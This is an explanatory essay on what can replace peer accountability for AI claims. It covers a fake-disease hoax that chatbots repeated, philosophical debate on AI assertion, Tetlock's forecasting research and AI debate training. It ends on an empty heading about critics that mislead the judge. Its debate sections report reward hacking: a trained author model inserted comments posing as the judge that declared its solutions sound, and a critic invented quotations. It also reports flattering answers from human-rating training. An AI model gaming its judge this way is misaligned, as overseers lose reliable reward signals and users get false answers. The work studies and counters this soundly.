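# What can do the work of peer accountability for an AI system's claims

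## How peers discipline a speaker's claims, and what an AI system lacks

Peer accountability is the pressure that informed colleagues put on one another's claims. Scientists, lawyers and doctors speak in front of people who can check them, and those who turn out to be confidently wrong may lose trust, work or the right to practise. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce claims in all of these fields. They have no career to protect, and philosophers disagree about whether anything that happens to a model after it makes a claim could count as a loss to it. This raises the question of whether models need a substitute for peer accountability to keep them truthful, and which substitute works. The failure at issue is confident error, which means stating a false claim with high confidence.

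An invented disease shows how differently people and chatbots fare after such an error. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. They posted two fake papers about it on a preprint server, where scientists share studies before peer review. One of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "relatively rare" and Google's Gemini was blaming it on blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some scientists cited the fake papers too.

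*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with darkened skin around the eyes, also included a reference to a fictitious disease. The journal's editor-in-chief withdrew the paper in March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and adds that the staff no longer trust the accuracy or origin of the work. It doesn't name the disease, though the paper's subject matches the hoax. The authors disagree with the decision. The process took sixteen months, but the retraction is now attached to the three authors' names, and any future editor can find it. The chatbots' answers went to individual users, and no editor could withdraw them. The next person to open Copilot saw no warning about its earlier answers.

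The retraction depended on someone being able to check the reference. It also depended on the paper carrying the names of people who expect to keep publishing, so the fault entered a record tied to a lasting identity. The retraction was a sanction, meaning a consequence that makes a speaker worse off for a bad claim. A sanction improves nothing unless it changes the speaker's later claims. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) made a similar point about a court filing that contained AI-invented material. The judge faulted the senior lawyer for firing the new colleague who had used the AI, when she could have used the mistake as a lesson.

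Chatbots have some of these parts more fully than others. People can check a chatbot's answer about as well as they can check a colleague's. A chatbot's track record is less reliable, because a company can put a new model behind an old product name, and users can then infer little about the new model from the old one's reputation. People disagree about whether a sanction can affect a model at all.

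How easily people can check a claim also varies by field, whether a human or a machine made the claim. A reader can look up a reference in minutes, but a forecast about a policy's effects may take decades to settle. A field has weak feedback when people find out whether a claim is true late, with great difficulty, or never. Such a field lacks an answer key, a trusted record of the right answers against which someone can check claims. Reputation may do little to discipline even human speakers there, a possibility that research on political experts has tested.

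### The dispute over AI assertion

Deb Roy, a professor at MIT, states the worry most broadly. In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay for The Atlantic, Roy (2026) argued that social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation all assume a lasting agent whose future can get worse because of what it has said. He finds no such agent in a language model and concludes, in the passage MIT News quotes, that "the human stakes that ordinarily anchor speech have nowhere to attach."

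Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, develop a worry of this kind into an argument about what it takes to assert something. Their account is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls normative, meaning that it treats norms as essential to the practice of asserting. It has two requirements. First, the speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they serve to report how things are. A model trained only to predict the next word in a text fails this requirement, since its outputs need only be probable. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a model into a usable product, may enable it to meet the requirement if the training aims at correct or well-supported answers. Second, those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it, and Butlin and Viebahn think that even fine-tuned models fail this requirement.

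*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) describes three conditions for sanction from a then forthcoming paper by Butlin and Viebahn. First, the audience must keep track of the speaker's credibility, as users of a chatbot can. Second, the speaker must be sensitive to that tracking. Some models may meet this condition, because human ratings of their answers shape them during fine-tuning. Third, losing credibility must be bad for the speaker, and the models don't meet this condition. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, to have interests that such a loss could damage. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either requirement.

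The example of a thermometer shows why they insist on the last condition. Suppose it has a button that users press when a reading is wrong, and it cleans and recalibrates itself after a certain number of presses. People are tracking its credibility and it responds to the tracking, yet it would be odd to say that anyone had sanctioned it, or that it had asserted anything about the temperature.

Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. They take seriously the objections to chatbot assertion, including doubts that chatbots understand their outputs or hold beliefs, but they think most of these objections show that chatbots have partial abilities rather than none. They draw on the way children learn to speak. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day has not clearly asserted that she went to the zoo. She is not sensitive to her reputation in the way an adult is, and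 losing credibility is not bad for her in any robust sense, but she can still learn when an adult corrects her. Williams and Bayne call such a speaker a "proto-asserter" and put chatbots in the same broad category, though they deny that chatbots are just like toddlers.

They also respond to the thermometer comparison. A thermometer cannot defend or explain a reading, and it cannot switch from statement to fiction, as a chatbot does when a user asks for a story. It also has nothing like a belief, while language models may have something closer to one. Williams and Bayne cite experiments in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting that activity made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne argue that if a thermometer had all of these features, the intuition that it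 asserts nothing would begin to weaken.

This is a good case against an all-or-nothing view of assertion. But it does not show that chatbots have the missing interest, and Williams and Bayne grant that chatbots may not be open to sanction in the full sense. The two sides largely agree that correction can change a model's later output, which is the point that matters most for truthfulness. They disagree about whether such correction is a sanction and about what to call the output.

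Even if correction works, users may still lack someone who owes them the truth. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* observes that claims create obligations to particular people. If a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, she owes it to you that this is true and that she had a good reason for telling you. When a chatbot gives the same answer and is wrong, the user looks for someone who owed them the truth. Löhr thinks that the chatbot's owner doesn't fit that role, and that the chatbot doesn't either, as we now understand responsibility. He would broaden the notion of responsibility to cover the chatbot, which would settle whom the user may blame but would not by itself make the next answer more accurate.

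### Making error costly without disgrace

The thermometer example can support the opposing view equally well. A thermometer feels no shame, but its readings still improve after people complain. Someone who wants accurate readings, and does not care whether they count as assertions, may need nothing more.

For language models, the nearest equivalent to the button is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that receive more reward. If false claims receive less reward than true ones, training steers the model away from them. The scoring can also reward calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the claims prove right. When a well-calibrated model makes claims with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 in 100 of them are true.

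In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argued for this approach before chatbots were in wide use. They agreed that ordinary accountability fits AI badly. Penalties for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish in a machine, and companies are deterred from lying partly because their employees can be personally liable. But they expected that AI systems could meet higher standards than people do, since evaluators can monitor them more closely and harsh penalties raise fewer objections. They proposed that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Training on curated texts and human judgements of truth would help models meet this standard, and independent bodies would certify systems and rule on disputed statements.

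They chose to test whether a statement is true rather than whether the model believes it. If a falsehood earns reward, a model can pass a test of belief by coming to believe the falsehood. Testing for truth prevents this, but it requires someone who knows what is true.

The main weakness of relying on human feedback is that it makes a system more accurate only if people penalise answers for being wrong. If they penalise whatever they dislike, the system will drift towards pleasing answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings has this flaw and rewards "politeness to persons, indifference to truth-conditions." Its example is a model that states the time of a meeting without access to any calendar. The answer is courteous and looks useful, but the model has no grounds for it. Evans and colleagues had warned of a cruder version, in which training a system to win clicks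 produces falsehoods optimised for clicks, perhaps without the developer's knowledge.

Both are close to reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. How much reward hacking is possible depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether to accept a claim or an answer. A judge can mark a smooth falsehood as false if there is an answer key. Otherwise the judge has to go by how convincing the answer looks, and training then strengthens whatever makes answers look convincing. Evans and colleagues compared the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. So training can work without a fear of disgrace, but it depends even more on having someone able to check, which is the part of peer accountability that weak feedback damages.

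### Where a consequence can land

In training, the consequence of a false claim is a change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. This can affect later claims more directly than a reprimand to a person does, because it alters the source of those claims in every copy of the model that the developer releases. But a user who catches a false claim after release cannot adjust the weights. At best, the developer receives the complaint and uses it to train a later version.

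After an AI system is released, users can stop relying on it if it has a bad record, and a platform can restrict what it publishes, as X does with the AI systems that write for its Community Notes. These consequences don't change the model itself, but they limit how many people its errors reach and give its developer a reason to build a better one. This works only if someone keeps a record for each system and can tell good claims from bad.

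A person or firm that stands behind a model's words can also bear the consequences, which philosophers call proxy assertion. Williams and Bayne describe a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and remains responsible for what she says in the shop. They doubt that the idea fits an ordinary chat, where no human has endorsed the words, but it fits a lawyer who signs a court filing. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with AI-invented material, typically fake citations. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 2026, according to Vaquill. Many of these cases end in a warning, but in November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney for dishonesty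 about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). It is hard to see deterrence in these numbers, but they cannot rule it out, because the count rises with the use of AI and the vigilance of courts, and many entries concern people without a lawyer, who have no professional standing to lose. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. One lawyer with nearly 40 years in practice had paid more than $73,000 in sanctions when he asked a court to limit his penalty for erroneous citations to $950, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Citations are also about the easiest claims to check, so proxy assertion should work better here than in a field with weak feedback. Even here,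 fining the lawyer does not change the model that invented the case.

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes that in high-stakes matters an AI system should assert or deny a claim only with a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it would have to return "Undetermined". He wants the grounds given in advance because human experts can answer for their claims afterwards, through correction, liability and reputation, but a machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly answerable for it. Asked whether a cabinet secretary was seriously corrupt, the system would have to show the committee finding it relied on and the sum of money it counted as serious, so that a citizen could dispute either. This does not depend on later discovering the truth, which makes it attractive where feedback is weak. However, the system would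 often decline to answer, and people would still have to set the standards and defend them.

Each of these arrangements replaces some part of peer accountability and depends on another part. Each therefore needs to be tested on whether it penalizes confident errors, and whether it still does so when there are no known correct answers to check against.

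## Political experts and forecasting tournaments: when reputation disciplines people

Political experts put their names to claims that may take years to settle. Their colleagues and rivals are watching, and the experts could lose their careers. If reputation can prevent confident error when feedback is weak, their forecasts should be fairly accurate, or at least not overconfident.

### Tetlock's study of expert forecasts

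The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to WNYC's *The guessing game*, he asked 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism about events inside and outside their own fields. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each on a scale from 0 to 10. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or higher. The Long Now Foundation (2007) counts 28,000 forecasts, while Begley, in *Why pundits get things wrong*, counts 82,361. The larger figure probably counts the three ratings for each question separately.

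Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The comparison group may have been more capable than that suggests. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, calls the group's members dilettantes but also sophisticated professionals. Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than the experts, a result that Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, thinks commentators rarely mention. So general knowledge helped, but specialist knowledge added little to it. The experts also overestimated the chance of change more than the dilettantes did. They could have corrected part of this error by assuming that things usually stay as they are.

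Tetlock checked whether experts with doctorates, policy experience or access to classified information forecast better, and at first found no advantage. Style of thinking mattered more. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and accept ambiguity, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

The experts whom the media featured most made the least accurate forecasts, according to Swedroe in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, and CXO Advisory adds that overconfidence rose with media prominence. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that an expert who wants attention should be "strident" and claim to know more than he does. The correlation doesn't show whether fame makes people bolder or producers invite bold people. Either way, the public was rewarding overconfidence, which a good reputation is supposed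 to rule out. But the experts gave these forecasts to a researcher, not to an audience, so the study measures how accurate people with reputations are and doesn't isolate the effect of putting those reputations at stake.

A reputation can survive a poor record partly because ordinary political claims are hard to score. A commentator who says that a government is in serious trouble can claim to be right if it falls within the year, and can say she gave no date if it lasts. Even a date may not settle how good a forecast was. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, imagine an expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so he was wrong about the five years but much closer than most of his colleagues.

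Tetlock and Mellers list other defences. An expert can blame an outside shock, or point out that nobody adopted the policy the forecast depended on. An expert can also say that a warning didn't come true because people acted on it, as perhaps happened with the Y2K computer bug. An analyst who exaggerated an enemy's strength can reply that underestimating it would have been the worse mistake. Because each of these defences is sometimes sound, an expert who was simply wrong can plausibly use them too.

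### Which audiences improve judgement

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, people need to expect questions from an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressed to justify something they have already said or done.

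People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it. Those who don't know have to imagine a critic's objections, and may discover a real one. Once people have committed themselves to a position, they tend to put their effort into defending it. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability improved calibration and made people take contrary evidence more seriously, and others in which it made people more defensive and more willing to keep putting money into failing investments.

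Conformity also appears among professionals. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy among staff from several agencies. When held accountable, they sometimes stressed whatever was acceptable to the group they answered to rather than the most accurate information. *Pride before the fall* (2016) reports four studies of people who stick to a failing decision. Overconfident people were more likely to do so when they decided in public, but not in private, and two of the studies supported concern for reputation as the explanation.

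This is awkward for the usual form of peer accountability. A scientist generally knows what her colleagues believe, and she has already published by the time they challenge her. Her peers are therefore close to the kind of audience that makes people conform before they make a claim and become defensive afterwards, so the fear of looking wrong can allow an error to persist.

### What happens to advisers who are confidently wrong

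Peer accountability also depends on listeners withdrawing their trust from the right people. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) asked participants to choose between two witnesses to a car accident. The study found that a witness's credibility depended on whether their confidence was justified, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) repeated part of this work online with 108 people. One witness was confident that he had identified a passenger, and the other was unsure. At first, 63 per cent of participants believed the confident witness. When they learned that both witnesses had picked the wrong man, the share fell to 22 per cent. Then they learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver, and the share returned to 63 per cent, though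 the witness's credibility rating did not fully recover.

In a second experiment, both witnesses picked the right man, but camera footage later showed that neither could have seen his face. Belief in the confident witness fell from 74 to 49 per cent. Listeners can therefore punish a speaker for making a confident claim without grounds, even when the claim is true. This could be useful when the truth never becomes known, as long as somebody can find out what evidence the speaker had.

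Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, explain such reactions by treating confidence as a kind of pledge. A speaker who sounds sure accepts a larger loss if the claim proves false, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. In their experiments, people followed the more confident of two advisers but trusted the hesitant one more after the advice turned out to be bad. Advisers whom people had followed for their confidence also lost more trust than those followed for their competence.

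Misplaced confidence damages an adviser's reputation only if people find out that the adviser was wrong. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this by asking people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either about 95 per cent or about 30 per cent confident and, independently of that, either always right or always wrong during the scored rounds. In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each guess. They gave the confident but wrong adviser the lowest credibility rating, 2.23 on a five-point scale, against 2.84 for the hesitant adviser who was also always wrong.

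A second study, with 377 participants, varied their access to feedback on the adviser's accuracy. Some got it free, some got none, and some could buy it before each photograph by giving up one ticket in a lottery for $100. Without feedback, participants moved 93 per cent of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60 per cent of the way towards a hesitant one's, whether or not the adviser was right.

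Participants who had to pay for feedback bought it about 22 per cent of the time. They bought it less often when the adviser was confident (an average of 0.63 times in five rounds) than when he was hesitant (1.58 times), although the confident advisers most needed checking. Confidence also made the advice more persuasive. Among participants who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice the influence of hesitant ones. Among those who did buy it, confidence made no difference, but these people had chosen to check and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

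Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explore the idea that even without feedback, people learn whom to trust by noticing who agrees with them when they feel sure. If so, listeners who are sure of a mistaken belief would come to trust advisers who share it.

The experiments with photographs and witnesses concern small errors, and most participants in the photograph studies were students. A larger limitation is that the researchers invented the speakers, so the experiments show how listeners treat a confident speaker who was wrong, but not whether a real speaker would speak more carefully next time.

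### Forecasts with dates and scores

Forecasting tournaments can test political experts because they leave little room for excuses. Organisers ask questions with a deadline and a clear outcome, and forecasters answer with probabilities. One question in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, was whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. A forecaster who answered 90 per cent could not later claim to have meant something else.

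The tournament used the Brier score. For each possible answer, the organisers squared the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not, then added up the results. Scores ran from 0 to 2, and lower was better. Someone who gave 75 per cent to the correct one of two answers would score 0.125, while someone who gave it 5 per cent would score 1.805. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

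Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared three ways of holding forecasters accountable during the tournament's fourth year. They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to the three systems and gave them up to 137 questions over ten months. Forecasters were judged only on accuracy under outcome accountability, and only on the quality of their work under process accountability. Half of the process score came from habits such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other trained forecasters, who rated the written explanations without knowing who wrote them. The hybrid system weighted outcomes and process equally.

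Many psychologists had favoured process accountability because they thought pressure for results makes people anxious and rigid, but it came last in this tournament. When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group, the mean Brier score was 0.277 for outcome accountability, 0.297 for the hybrid and 0.330 for process. Individual forecasters accountable for outcomes were about as accurate as those accountable for process on early questions and more accurate on later ones, which suggests that they were learning from their scores. Chang and colleagues think earlier experiments missed the effect because most lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers and little role for chance.

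In a separate comparison, forecasters with no accountability scored 0.411, while a group accountable for outcomes scored 0.282. This gap is larger but harder to interpret, because the forecasters without accountability also had no feedback or training, and Chang and colleagues warn that the groups were not well matched. Training probably explains little of the difference, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did about as well as trained ones. The lack of feedback may explain much more.

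Process accountability did produce more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6 per cent of the explanations they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2 per cent of those from the outcome group. These changes usually improved the forecasts, whichever group the explanation came from. But the process group's own forecasts were not the most accurate, so a judge who had only the explanations could easily have picked the wrong group.

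People can also manipulate outcome scores. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. A manager of analysts could similarly inflate scores by adding easy questions. Tournament forecasters had less opportunity to do this because the organisers wrote the questions and kept the scores.

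A bad forecast in the tournament brought only a poor score and a lower ranking. Yet forecasters who faced this mild penalty became more accurate than colleagues judged only on their methods. Pundits have much more to lose, but they seldom have to face a count of their errors. A regular, unambiguous record seems to matter more than how severe the disgrace is, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

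### When experience teaches experts to be right

Kahneman and Klein help explain why a record works in some fields and not in others. Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein, who had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the field is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had a real chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses can sense an infection in a newborn before blood tests come back positive, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters have no comparable cues.

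Kahneman and Klein also warn that feeling sure is a poor sign of being right. An intelligence analyst who gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgements may become just as confident in long-term ones, where feedback on failures is delayed and unclear. Feedback can also be misleading. An early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept proving correct because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was spreading the infection himself.

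In their view, Tetlock's experts failed because long-range political forecasting is impossible. That explains the experts' inaccuracy but does not excuse their confidence. An expert who cannot tell which of three outcomes will occur can still give them equal probabilities, and a proper scoring rule would reward her for it. Reputation could too, but only if her audience valued an admission of ignorance, and the link between fame and overconfidence suggests that pundits rarely have such an audience.

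Scoring cannot always replace reputation where reputation fails, because it needs known outcomes. Chang and colleagues' forecasters got about three accuracy scores a month, and the researchers leave open whether the results would hold with fewer chances to learn. Process accountability may suit claims that no event will settle, since reviewers can examine a forecaster's reasoning at once. But the process score in this tournament also depended partly on known outcomes, because the researchers chose which habits to reward by checking which ones went with accuracy in three earlier years of scored forecasts.

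## Google DeepMind's debate training: a critic that gains when the answer fails

An opponent can challenge a claim even if no event will ever settle it. Scientists look for flaws in one another's arguments long before anyone knows the truth, and a rival who finds one benefits. Debate uses this rivalry to train AI by having models argue against each other before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for questions that people cannot judge unaided. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they add that only experiments can show where this holds.

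In the debate game, two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A judge then picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever most damages the other's answer. This also gives each debater a reason to start with an answer that will survive the other's objections.

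A debate can be far shorter than the full argument behind it. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a billion, and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 30 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to show that a judge capable only of quick checks could, in theory, settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one speaker, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies them.

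Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge model that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4 per cent if the liar could change its answer during the debate.

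### A flaw that nobody can find

The theory assumes that Bob can always tell which half contains the lie, but in an obfuscated argument he can't. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a huge number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false. To identify which one, he would have to find a factor, which is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty. Alice will probably be right about whichever range he challenges.

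Such arguments also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, so they are not limited to number theory. A human reviewer can likewise be sure that a 200-page argument is wrong but unable to find the faulty step.

Prover-estimator debate lets Bob express that kind of doubt. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right, and her gain depends on the size of his error. They repeat this with the parts of the claim she chose, until the judge rules directly on the last one.

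Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten parts of that claim, his error falls to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw, and Bob can admit that he can't find it without losing much.

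Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can almost always secure a certain minimum reward on average in this game, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that, against a good enough estimator, a lying prover averages at most that minimum multiplied by the share of questions it answers truthfully, plus a small margin. A prover that answers 60 per cent of questions truthfully would therefore get little more than 60 per cent of that minimum. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, and the amount it needs rises so steeply with the number of smaller claims that Alice can make only a few per round.

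A suitable argument must be stable, and the prover must be able to back up every step. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A lower ρ is better. A conclusion that rests on the majority of many studies can have a low ρ, while in a proof where every step must hold, ρ can be as high as the number of steps. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check the mathematical steps while debate handles the less exact ones.

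The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one needs the true answers at every step, so real training would have to find one by other means. The original definition of stability contained a mistake that undermined the main theorem, and the three researchers who found and repaired it are now co-authors.

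The same three, with Brown-Cohen, later designed a protocol that replaces the probabilities with random checks, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice might say, for example, that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, where both sides agree that the majority decides. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching a lie, without knowing which papers are bad. If he makes ten such picks, the chance that they all miss is only about one in twenty. But if Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him win just by showing that her argument is that sensitive.

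This protocol handles the same class of stable arguments, but its guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult but not inspect. However, the protocol requires repeated debates. If Alice's argument has three layers and Bob has a one in four chance of success at each, he is guaranteed only to catch a lie in at least one debate out of 64.

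Both protocols assume that the judge answers the last and smallest question correctly. This requires much less than an answer key to the original question, which makes debate attractive where feedback is weak, but somebody must still be able to tell whether a single paper is sound. It is also unclear whether models will learn the strategies the proofs describe. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate over long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

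### An author, a critic and eight votes

Google DeepMind has had more success with a simpler game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both author and critic. The author solved mathematics problems, and the critic looked for faults in the solutions and reported them to a judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward instead of a person.

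The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept fixed during training. Working alone, it could solve about 66 per cent of the problems. The author started slightly below this level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. They had known answers, but in the debate runs the researchers used the answers only to measure the results.

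The author first reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and picks the author as the winner if it finds the final answer right, or the critic if it finds the answer wrong. The judge votes eight times because its verdicts vary. The author's reward, r, is its share of the votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

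Suppose the author writes a fluent solution with a wrong answer. Without a critic, the judge would accept it in seven votes out of eight, so the author would earn 0.875 and training would make such solutions more likely. If a critic points out the faulty step and only two of the eight votes go to the author, the author earns 0.25 and the critic earns 0.75. If another attempt at the same problem reaches the right answer and keeps six votes, the author earns 0.75 for it, and training shifts the model towards the correct attempt.

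In one of the real exchanges, the author had to find the smallest value of an algebraic expression. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that no positive numbers could produce the author's answer, and the judge ruled against the author.

At its peak, the author trained with a critic solved 74.7 per cent of problems it had not seen in training, compared with 72.6 per cent for the author trained without one. An author trained directly on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, a rough ceiling. Adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The comparison uses four runs with a critic, three without and one on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats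 repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

### Why a steady judge matters more than two points

Without a critic, the author's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. The author had learned to add comments, written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic, that declared the solution sound. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by the 60 per cent mark. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the author still took shortcuts, but it did not develop these tricks, and its accuracy levelled off without collapsing.

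Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are no better than chance. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers both lower the coefficient, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

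This steadiness matters more than the two points because the researchers used the true answers to find each run's peak. Nobody could do this in a field with weak feedback. The developer would see only the reward, which kept improving as the answers got worse, and would probably train past the peak without noticing. The figure of 72.6 per cent therefore overstates how well training without a critic would work in such a field, since a developer could stop at the peak only by luck.

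Some of the steadiness may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the author's solutions. But the author's accuracy levelled off by about 40 per cent of the way through training and then stayed level, which slow learning alone does not easily explain.

Another experiment suggests why the author learns to hack a judge so easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the author's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. This may be because a judge has much the same blind spots on every problem, while the mathematics needed varies.

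The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The author then hacked the judge faster. Adding a critic made the judge more reliable and the author more accurate, and letting the author write a rebuttal improved both further. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic alone. The normal judge gained nothing from the rebuttal. Debate thus partly made up for a judge that could not check the answers for itself, which is encouraging for fields with weak feedback. The exchanges were less encouraging, because the critic invented quotations from the author's solution and the author replied with capital letters and accusations.

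Rewards also had a stronger effect than instructions. When the researchers told the author to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. The critic's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, since a critic that receives 1 − r loses reward by agreeing.

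### Critics that mislead the judge

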